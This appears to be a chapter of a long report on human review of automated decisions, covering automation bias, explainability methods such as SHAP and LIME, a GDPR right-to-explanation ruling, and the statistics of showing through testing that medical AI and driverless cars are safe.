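Wilson and colleagues criticize the phrase "human in the loop" and infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That goes beyond the evidence. The 0.54 loss is relative to the AI alone, so when the model improves, a team's results can improve even as it falls further behind the AI. In the same group of experiments, where the AI was stronger, people with AI still outperformed people alone by 0.74.

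Almost all the variation between the results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so a pooled average is a poor guide to any particular clinic or benefits office. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which makes the experiments relevant to human review. But researchers chose the tasks and ran many of the experiments on their own platforms. The experiments also predate today's models, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the unfavourable case has probably become more common.

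### Why errors get past reviewers

Automation bias can make people follow bad advice despite contrary evidence, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. In a survey of oversight policies, Ben Green describes London police officers who reviewed matches from live facial recognition and judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. Agreeing with a machine can also make people more certain without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents gave reasons for revising their readings after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, they cited an overlooked finding about as often as greater trust in the AI. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

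Rare errors are hard to catch. If software is wrong in 0.5% of cases, a radiologist who reviews 40 films a day sees one error a week on average. If one error in ten is dangerous, the radiologist sees a dangerous one about once in ten weeks. The software is right on all the other films, which gives the radiologist reason to relax. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the result "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance the evidence supports. Severe failures may be too rare to close the gap, so it may first become visible in a case with serious consequences.

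Careful review is expensive when there are many decisions. If an agency makes 10,000 benefit decisions a month, spending two minutes on each takes about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. Spending twenty minutes on each takes about 21 jobs. A manager who bought the software to reduce staffing will probably plan for closer to two minutes, which leaves little time to open the claimant's file.

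Some reviewers could not catch errors even with enough time, because they lack the necessary evidence. A person who sees only the software's summary of a claim can check whether the summary is plausible, but not whether it is true. Lack of feedback also deprives reviewers of evidence over time. The professionals in the Commission's study complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well, so they could not judge the AI's performance or their own.

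A reviewer may also spot an error and not correct it. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that someone can be formally in the loop without the authority or incentive to object. If overriding the system requires a written justification and approving takes one click, approving is safer for the reviewer's career. Skill also fades with disuse, so a radiologist who has spent years confirming the software's readings may be less able to contradict them.

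### Oversight that makes weak systems acceptable

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that laws depend on oversight that reviewers mostly cannot provide. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

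Green sees two flaws in requiring human review. The first is the lack of evidence that reviewers can catch an algorithm's errors. The second, which follows from the first, is that a government can add a reviewer and adopt an error-prone algorithm it would hesitate to let decide alone. If the reviewer can't correct the errors, the public gets the algorithm's decisions with a false sense of security, and blame moves from the vendor and the agency to the caseworker who approved the output.

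Green gives examples of officials reasoning this way. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing. The court acknowledged the score's imperfections and relied on judges to exercise discretion in each case. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores reports of child neglect and abuse, argued that its tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their own judgement.

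The Allegheny case also counts against the broadest version of Green's claim. Green cites an evaluation which found that the county's staff overrode many of the tool's errors, a rare case in which the promised protection partly worked. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before adopting it, with evidence for any human oversight they propose. Green does not want governments to remove the reviewer and leave the algorithm in charge.

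Wilson and colleagues (2026) use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for when companies and commentators mention a human to present a system in the best light. They also describe a legal incentive to do so. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could have gained by saying a human was involved without saying what the person did. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to look for evidence that the human affects the outcome.

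Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement. A company can end up with this kind of oversight by accident if it hires competent reviewers and then doubles their caseload year after year until they can only confirm the software's output. Neither paper estimates how common the practice is. Both make conceptual and institutional arguments and rely on earlier experiments for evidence that review is weak.

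### What better review might achieve

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that many of these experiments tested poor review. Laypeople with a few facts on a screen are no substitute for a judge with a case file, and a radiologist rating films in an experiment can't call the patient's doctor. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) notes that direct evidence on many of the suspected biases in breast imaging is still limited. Trials with working officials are possible, and *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes a randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, on how a risk score affects judges' pretrial decisions.

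But reviewers may not do better in more realistic tests. In the mammogram study, almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave readers more chances to become suspicious than a working system would. A catch rate measured on one mix of cases also may not hold for another. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists unconsciously change their threshold for calling a film abnormal when software sends them a list with an unusually high share of cancers.

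The better argument for human review is that it has worked under certain conditions. People improved on the AI where they were stronger at the task, and making a judgement before seeing the machine's answer helped even laypeople. Kasneci and Kasneci say a reviewer needs time, expertise, access to the primary evidence, authority to change the result, and protection from the organisation's pressure to agree. A radiologist, for example, needs the original film and earlier scans, enough time to read them, and a manager who does not treat disagreement as delay. Such a reviewer would probably outperform a hurried one, but the experiments on pretrial scores and hiring did not test all these conditions together.

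Kasneci and Kasneci also want organisations to measure whether review is working. Organisations can record the time spent on each case, track how often reviewers override the system and whether the overrides were right, and plant known errors in the queue to see how many the reviewers catch. About 100 planted errors would give the catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. The approval rate alone is a poor measure, because reviewers who approve 99% of outputs unchanged may have an excellent model or may have stopped checking.

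Average accuracy can also fail to reflect a reviewer's most valuable work. A reviewer of prescription renewals may matter most for stopping the one that would have killed the patient, and an experiment with a few dozen cases per person would probably not include such a prescription. Experiments that measure only accuracy therefore can't rule out that rare interventions justify having reviewers. Defenders of review can't assume that they do, either, because people are least likely to notice rare errors.

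### What weak review means for the safety case

The fewer errors reviewers catch, the less a safety case can rely on them. The hospital in the earlier example met its limit of 0.2% missed tumours only by assuming that radiologists catch 60% of the software's misses. If a test with planted errors shows that they catch only 20%, the true rate is 0.4%, twice the limit. Removing the radiologists would raise it to the software's own miss rate of 0.5%. That increase of 0.1 percentage points is smaller than the 0.3 implied by the safety case, but it would take the hospital still further from its limit. Such a test result gives the hospital a reason to improve the software or the review, but does not show that the software is safe without review.

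To justify removing the reviewer on safety grounds, an organisation has to compare the machine's performance with and without human review, then ask whether the better of the two is good enough. Regulators have sometimes accepted that the machine performs better alone. According to RAPS's *Software as a Medical Device*, a textbook on regulation, the US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of one application that reads PCR tests, which detect genetic material, to prevent laboratory staff from intervening, because the AI is more precise and reliable alone than with a biologist. The textbook adds that systems trained on few examples of a rare disease may still need a person.

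The pretrial score outperformed the people who used it, yet it still wrongly flagged one in ten of the defendants who complied. A court that let the score decide alone would jail some of those defendants before trial without a judge hearing what the score had left out.

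## What explanations are for when nobody reads them before the decision takes effect

Much of the research on explainable medical AI assumes one reader, the clinician who is about to act on an output. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, consulted 10 clinical stakeholders and defined explainability in healthcare as a set of measurable attributes that help clinicians calibrate their trust in a model. A fully automated decision has no such reader. An organisation that removes its reviewers still has reason to produce explanations, because other people read them, some before the system goes into use and some after it has caused harm.

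### Five readers

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) classifies explanations by who wants them, for what purpose and when. It also distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a model behaves overall, from local ones, which concern a single output. The table adapts this scheme to the software that reports chest X-rays.

| Reader | When they need the explanation | What they want to know | Kind |
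|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Before the report goes out | Whether to accept this result | Mostly local |
| Developer | During design and after failures | What the model relies on and how to correct it | Both |
| Safety assessor | Before approval | Whether the model relies on real signs of disease | Global |
| Accident investigator | After a patient comes to harm | Why the software missed this tumour and whether it will miss others | Both |
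| Patient | After the report | Why the software called the film normal and whether to object | Local |

If a hospital removes the radiologist, other people still need explanations, but they can usually wait longer for them, which gives designers more freedom. One explanation method that McDermid and colleagues tried took a minute or two on a modest computer, which is too slow for a driver but fast enough for an investigator. They doubt that drivers of highly automated cars would use explanations on the road anyway. A manufacturer might therefore be justified in choosing a more powerful model, provided that investigators can still explain its outputs after a crash.

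When there is no reviewer, an investigator can't ask anyone what they saw and thought at the time, and has to reconstruct the decision from the film and the exact version of the model that analyzed it. If the hospital has since installed an update and deleted the old version, any new explanation will describe different software. Gigiu recommends linking every stored explanation to the version of the model and data that produced it.

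Courts may need the same records. In *Explainability matters*, Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) contrast an "Oracle", which gives no explanations, with an "AI Colleague", which does. They argue that both explainability and the level of automation affect how a court divides liability between the medical side and the manufacturer.

### Explanations as evidence of safety

Engineers normally check safety-critical software against a specification written in advance. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, start from the fact that machine learning often has no such specification. Nobody can write down exactly which combination of measurements means a patient is ready to come off a ventilator, so developers train a model on past patients instead. People also can't read what the model has learned the way they can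 read ordinary code. Explanations partly make up for both problems by letting experts compare what the model relies on with what they know about the disease.

Jia and colleagues apply this reasoning to software that advises intensive-care staff on ventilators and show where explanations would support the claims in its safety case. They conclude that explanations are valuable evidence but cannot establish safety on their own. An explanation may show that a model uses sensible inputs without showing how often the model is wrong.

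For the same clinical task, McDermid and colleagues trained two neural networks on 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready to come off the ventilator within the next hour. On separate test patients, one was right 86.5% of the time and the other 87.1%. They then measured how much each network relied on each of its 25 inputs. The first gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity and more weight to things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The second relied more on age and gender.

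An assessor who saw only the accuracy figures would have had little reason to prefer either network. The assessor can use the explanations to decide what to test next, such as the error rates for women and for older patients, without any clinician reading them at the bedside. The explanations alone don't settle the choice, because a network that ignores gender can still produce worse results for women if other inputs act as proxies for it.

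### The NHS framework without a clinician

The five checkpoints in Gigiu's Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework each add explanations to an existing NHS safety document. Gigiu assumes that clinicians will read the system's outputs and does not discuss fully automated decisions. But each checkpoint has an intended reader, so we can infer what would happen without clinicians. Three checkpoints would still produce evidence, one would produce some, and one would lose its purpose.

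Explanations are still useful for **hazard identification**, where their readers are developers and safety officers. Developers examine which inputs the model relies on across all patients and record anything worrying in the hazard log. In Gigiu's simulated sepsis system, this step revealed that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count.

Explanations are also still useful for **validation**, although this requires clinical knowledge. During development, before the system treats anyone, the team can generate explanations for individual test cases and have clinicians check whether they fit accepted medical reasoning.

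**Clinical evaluation** has clinicians try out the heat maps and dashboards to see whether they can understand and use them, so it loses its purpose when no clinician reviews the decision. The hospital would need a new study with the remaining readers, such as patients and the family doctors who receive the reports.

Part of the **risk control** checkpoint still applies when no human reviews the decision. This checkpoint gathers the earlier findings into the safety case and links each hazard to the measures that reduce it. The record that developers found bias in the sepsis model and retrained it remains valid. The safety team has to remove any entry that relies on a clinician to notice a strange alert and override it, then reassess the residual risk.

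Explanations are still useful for surveillance after release, and this use becomes more important without clinicians, who might have noticed odd alerts themselves. The hospital uses the explanations to track whether the model's reliance on each input changes over time. If a laboratory starts reporting lactate in different units, for example, the explanations might show a sudden change in lactate's influence weeks before anyone counts the missed cases. A stable pattern is weaker evidence that the model still works, because a model can keep relying on the same inputs while the disease or the patients change.

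### The AI Airlock simulation

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has also asked what different readers need. Its AI Airlock programme brings companies and regulators together to examine real medical AI products. On 18 March 2025, MHRA held an online workshop with people from the NHS, industry, universities and regulators, which it describes in *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*. The workshop was a structured discussion rather than an experiment, despite being called a "simulation", and nobody measured whether explanations changed anyone's decisions. MHRA's *AI Airlock simulation workshops* (2025) notes that the resulting documents are not formal guidance.

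In small groups, participants discussed OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts facts from the patient's records and another matches them to treatments, using sources such as national guidelines and clinical trials. The groups considered three ways to explain its suggestions:

- a written statement of how the system works in general
- a step-by-step account of how it reached a particular suggestion
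- charts that show how much each piece of information affected the output

Participants agreed that explanations should differ by reader. Regulators need to understand the model's behaviour across all cases, while clinicians need to know why it made a particular suggestion. Most patients want a clear account of a decision about their health without technical detail. Too much information can reduce confidence and too little can encourage blind trust, so many participants favoured a short summary with more detail for those who want it.

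They also wanted the step-by-step accounts to state what information was missing. OncoFlow reads records, which may not mention that a patient lives alone or dreads a particular side effect. Currently, a clinician who knows the patient can supply those facts. If the system acted alone, a note about missing information would protect the patient only by triggering something, such as a rule that stops the treatment order.

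Workshop participants reached no settled view on human oversight. One thought the need for explanations depends more on what a system is used for than on whether a human is in the loop. Others doubted that people could detect errors in a complex system's reasoning, and warned against using a second AI to check the first, since both could be wrong. Participants also questioned the charts, because SHAP and LIME, two popular methods of producing them, rely on models that need explaining too.

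### How an explanation can be plausible but wrong

A feature-attribution explanation estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. A common method is to change an input, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. The resulting explanation can look reasonable and still misrepresent the model.

Suppose a phone company's software scores applicants for risk and refuses anyone who scores 60 or more. Everyone starts with 10 points. The software adds 80 points if the applicant has missed a payment, recently moved house, or both. It adds 5 points if the applicant is under 25. An applicant who is 23, has missed a payment and has just moved therefore scores 95.

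To explain the refusal, a second program replaces the applicant's details with unremarkable ones and records the new score.

| Details the program replaces | New score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 95 | 0 |
| Recent move | 95 | 0 |
| Age | 90 | 5 |
| Missed payment and recent move together | 15 | 80 |

If the program changes only one detail at a time, it will report that age mattered most and that the missed payment and the move didn't matter. A reader may believe this, since young people often have short credit histories. But age contributed 5 points, and the applicant would have been refused at any age. McDermid and colleagues warn that, for complex models, the explanation depends strongly on which inputs the program changes together.

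SHAP is designed to avoid this problem by using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The program adds the applicant's real details to an unremarkable profile one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score that each one makes. The missed payment adds 80 points in the half of the orders where it comes before the move and nothing in the other half, so its average is 40. The move also averages 40, and age averages 5. These add up to 85 points, the difference between the unremarkable profile's score of 10 and the applicant's 95. With 25 inputs, as in the ventilator networks, there are more than 33 million combinations, so SHAP normally estimates the values.

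LIME creates many variations of the applicant's data, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula is meant to imitate the model only for people very similar to this applicant.

The Shapley values are a better explanation than the one based on age, but they can also mislead. The score would still be 95 without the missed payment, but an applicant who reads that the missed payment was worth 40 points might expect the score to drop to 55, which would mean acceptance.

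An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model works, and plausible if it convinces the reader. Gigiu's validation checkpoint mostly tests plausibility, because clinicians judge whether the explanations fit medical reasoning. To test faithfulness, an assessor can use the explanation to predict what the model will do with altered cases, then run the model on those cases and compare. In this example, running the model on one altered case would show that the prediction of 55 is wrong.

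Gigiu acknowledges that SHAP and LIME can give different results depending on how they sample the data, and wants safety teams to report how stable the explanations are. Similarly, changing a language model's instructions can alter the reasons it gives without any apparent change in accuracy, so its written explanations need to be tested separately. Without a reviewer who knows the case, a false explanation can go unchecked into an accident report or a refusal letter.

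### Accuracy, interpretable models and reasons

London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that demonstrated accuracy can matter more than the ability to explain a decision. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still use lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding why it works. Because medical theories are often incomplete, a treatment can fail despite a convincing rationale, or work when nobody can explain it. On this view, a hospital considering tumour-detection software should first ask whether trials show that it finds tumours.

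The two ventilator networks are an objection to London's view, because they were almost equally accurate but used age and gender differently. A defender of that view could reply that the remedy is to measure error rates separately for men and women, and for young and old. That works only for the differences somebody thinks to measure, and explanations can suggest which ones to look for.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers don't have to choose between accuracy and explanation. She says a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. She thinks developers should instead build models that people can understand directly, such as a short scorecard or a small decision tree. The phone company's rule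 takes three sentences to state, and publishing it would tell applicants more than either set of attributions.

Whether Rudin's approach reduces accuracy is disputed. Rudin holds that interpretable models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure. Participants in the MHRA workshop also heard that the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is a myth.

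McDermid and colleagues disagree. They consider interpretable models less powerful than many other methods, and would weigh performance against explainability for each system rather than require interpretable models for every critical decision. Rudin's approach is also harder to apply to an X-ray, where a single pixel means nothing by itself, although Rudin describes image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples.

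*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard) defends interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice" that sacrifices accuracy and so leads to deaths. It argues that clinicians may choose an interpretable system over a more accurate one they can't understand, and that an accurate system can't save lives if nobody uses it. This argument is much weaker when the software acts alone, because no clinician has to be persuaded to follow each output. It still applies to patients, who can refuse the treatment or ignore the report.

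Others think that people are owed reasons however accurate the system is. McDermid and colleagues help to show what this demand involves. SHAP and similar methods describe how a model reached an output, but they don't justify it. A program can report that a missed payment raised an applicant's risk score, but the people who designed and adopted the system must answer whether one missed payment is a fair reason to refuse someone a phone contract. Using an interpretable model doesn't settle this either, because a clear rule can still be unfair.

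The argument for valuing accuracy over explanation is persuasive for medical scans but much less so for credit. Its supporters can point out that people often explain their own decisions poorly, and that a patient with cancer would probably rather have a correct diagnosis than a well-explained mistake. With a scan, a biopsy can later show whether the diagnosis was right. A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, so it has less evidence of accuracy to offer in place of reasons. The applicant may also know something that would change the decision, but needs the reasons to know what to say.

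### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

European law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that no human reviewed. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a woman a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

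An Austrian court found this inadequate, but CK had to go to another court in Vienna to enforce the first court's decision. The second court saw clear signs that the information was also untrue, because the score Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK showed very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The second court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required the company to tell her.

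The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The word "actually" means that the explanation is legally required to be faithful to the process that was used. If Dun & Bradstreet had produced two different results for the woman in the case, it had to explain why they differed and how it had arrived at the one that counted against her.

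The explanation must also be short and clear enough for the person to understand the decision and use their right under Article 22 of the GDPR to contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

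That suggestion suits an applicant better than a list of percentages, but companies would have to apply it with care. A company could truthfully tell the 23-year-old in the earlier example that neither a clean payment record nor staying at the same address would have made a difference, while leaving out that the two changes together would have cut the score from 95 to 15.

The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

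The ruling does less to help applicants check an explanation for themselves. The Vienna court's expert had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could verify the explanation. The Court of Justice did not require all of this. Where the evidence includes trade secrets or other people's data, an authority or a court may have to do the checking. But somebody first has to suspect that the explanation is false. CK had an unusually clear reason to suspect this, because her refusal contradicted the score she had been sent.

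## How much testing can show that a system is safe without review

An organisation that stops reviewing individual decisions usually relies on a measured error rate to show that the system is safe. It runs the system on many cases, counts the failures and argues that the failure rate will be similar in future cases. Nobody has to understand how the system works to make this argument, but when failures are rare, it takes far more test cases than most people expect.

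### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability *p*, and a failure on one case makes failure on another neither more nor less likely. The chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* independent trials with no failures, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of *n* trials.

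| Trials | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.016% (about 1 in 6,300) |

A single failure raises the bound by more than half, from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. A team that wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 while allowing for one failure therefore needs about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. The team should decide on that allowance before testing, because if it extends the test whenever it dislikes the result, it will eventually pass a bad system.

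A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A system that fails 1% of the time has an 8% chance of getting through 250 trials without a failure. Requiring a clean record can also rule out good systems. The hospital in the earlier example tolerates missed tumours in 0.2% of its reports, so it would need 1,500 films without a miss. Software that misses tumours in 0.1% of films, half the permitted rate, would pass that test only 22% of the time. A fairer test would use more films and allow a few misses.

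### How far a driverless car must drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

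That was the optimistic case, because it assumed no deaths. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a company would need to drive them about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, which would take the same fleet 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended pilot studies, other kinds of testing, and regulations designed to change as evidence arrived.

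Their arithmetic still holds, but fleets have grown much larger. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015. Google's project later became Waymo. Even when Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to match the average American driver. By June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

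The required distance also depends on the size of the improvement. If a fleet caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers instead of 20% fewer, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that it was safer. Human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause about six deaths over that distance. The fleet would have to cause two or fewer to show with 95% confidence that it was safer, and it would have an 87% chance of doing so. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can gather evidence about them sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect even a 20% improvement in the injury rate.

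It takes far less testing to show that a system is dangerous than to show that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system called Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a test track in Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver.

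### Waymo's record and its human benchmark

Waymo publishes its crash counts next to the number it would expect if average human drivers covered the same distance in the same places. The table gives its figures through June 2026. The totals in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's published reductions.

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
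| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Chance can't plausibly explain differences this large. But the reductions are only as accurate as the middle column, which is an estimate. Waymo starts with police crash records and mileage data for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. For the any-injury figure, it adds crashes to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

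These adjustments are reasonable, and they greatly affect the results. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles, but the human benchmark is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%, against 71% in Phoenix) because the estimate for human drivers is higher there.

In *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) left the human figures as the police had recorded them and reduced the Waymo figures instead. They read the company's crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

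Teoh and colleagues estimated an injury rate for human drivers in the San Francisco area of 1.27 per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark. They included the whole urban area and did not adjust for Waymo's choice of streets. The two methods still produce almost the same overall reduction in injury crashes, which is good evidence that the reduction is real. The size of the benefit in a particular city is less certain. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds.

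They also noticed that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle have also fallen by 82%. Empty cars therefore probably account for only a small part of the improvement.

Other critics object that the average driver is too low a standard. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, a 2026 paper that discusses Tesla's driver-supervised system, notes that the average includes drunk drivers and older cars without modern safety equipment. For Waymo, the age of the cars seems to make little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers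 overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Correcting for drunk driving is harder, because nobody records how many miles drunk people drive.

Even the independent study relied on Waymo for the number of miles its cars had driven. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, and most of Waymo's competitors publish little or nothing. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims. It also quotes Waymo's claim that its cars are "more than 10 times safer" than the average driver. Waymo's figures support that claim for serious injuries, where the ratio is about 19 to 1, but not for all injuries, where it is between 5 and 6 to 1.

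### Adding what was known before the test

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have run simulations, or built in a simple backup that stops the car when the main software malfunctions. Bayesian inference can take account of this evidence. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates the prior as test results come in. But when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and assessors can seldom justify one shape over another.

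Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to judge how much testing can show about a system's safety. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design target". The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement leads to the least favourable conclusion.

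After a test without failures, that worst prior has a simple form. It places the assessor's 90% exactly at the design target, although the system might be better than that. It places the other 10% just above the failure rate that the assessor hopes to rule out, where a bad system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The assessor's confidence after *n* trials is then:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

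Here θ is the confidence before the test, ε is the design target and *p* is the failure rate to rule out.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a car designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and ask how far it must drive to show that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who is 90% confident in the design starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. Being 95% confident requires odds of 19 to 1, so the driving must slightly more than double the odds. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, and improving them the necessary 171-fold takes 476 million miles.

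The same formula works for software that makes individual decisions. Suppose its designers aim for one failure in 100,000 decisions and the assessor wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the designers met their goal, about 8,300 decisions without a failure are enough. If the assessor is only 10% confident, it takes about 57,000. The rule of three requires 30,000.

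The result then depends on what justifies the 90% prior confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues base it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and on the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. Software that reads X-rays may have no simple backup that can detect a missed tumour, and few comparable products have been in use long enough to provide a record. A developer who can't justify high prior confidence may need more testing under this method than under the rule of three.

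The conservative method also requires much more testing after many deaths. Suppose 43 people die during testing and the company wants to show that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers. A conventional calculation requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 79 billion, even if the assessor was initially 90% confident that the cars met their design target of being 100 times safer. That many deaths would be unlikely if the cars met the target, so the assessor loses most of that confidence. Under this method, no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the design target unless the assessor has further evidence to add to the prior.

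### Where test results stop applying

These calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the existing miles are enough. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs about 19 million more miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than it needed in the first city, because the assessor's initial confidence in the design applied to the first city and their belief that the second is no worse is weaker. For the same reason, a hospital that buys X-ray software tested elsewhere needs evidence that its patients and scanners are similar.

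The same calculation applies to a software update. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only for the version that produced them, and each new version needs some road testing. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. Its 271.3 million miles are therefore strong evidence about how the company develops and releases software, and weaker evidence about the version now in use. Before approving a release, Waymo tests it separately against acceptance criteria. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether the approval process worked.

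Failures may also come in groups. If a test uses 30,000 films from 3,000 patients, and the software tends to get all ten of a patient's films right or all ten wrong, the hospital has closer to 3,000 independent trials. A test with no failures then shows a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 10,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to such cases by treating the chance of a failure right after another as a separate unknown. Grouped failures also matter after release, when one faulty update can cause the same mistake in every hospital at once.

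A large test can contain very little evidence about a small group. If 300 of the 30,000 films come from patients with a rare lung condition, finding no errors on those films shows only that the software fails on fewer than 1% of films from such patients. Likewise, if 1% of the films contain a tumour, the software has had only 300 chances to miss one. Even if it missed none in the test, it could still miss up to 1% of tumours in use.

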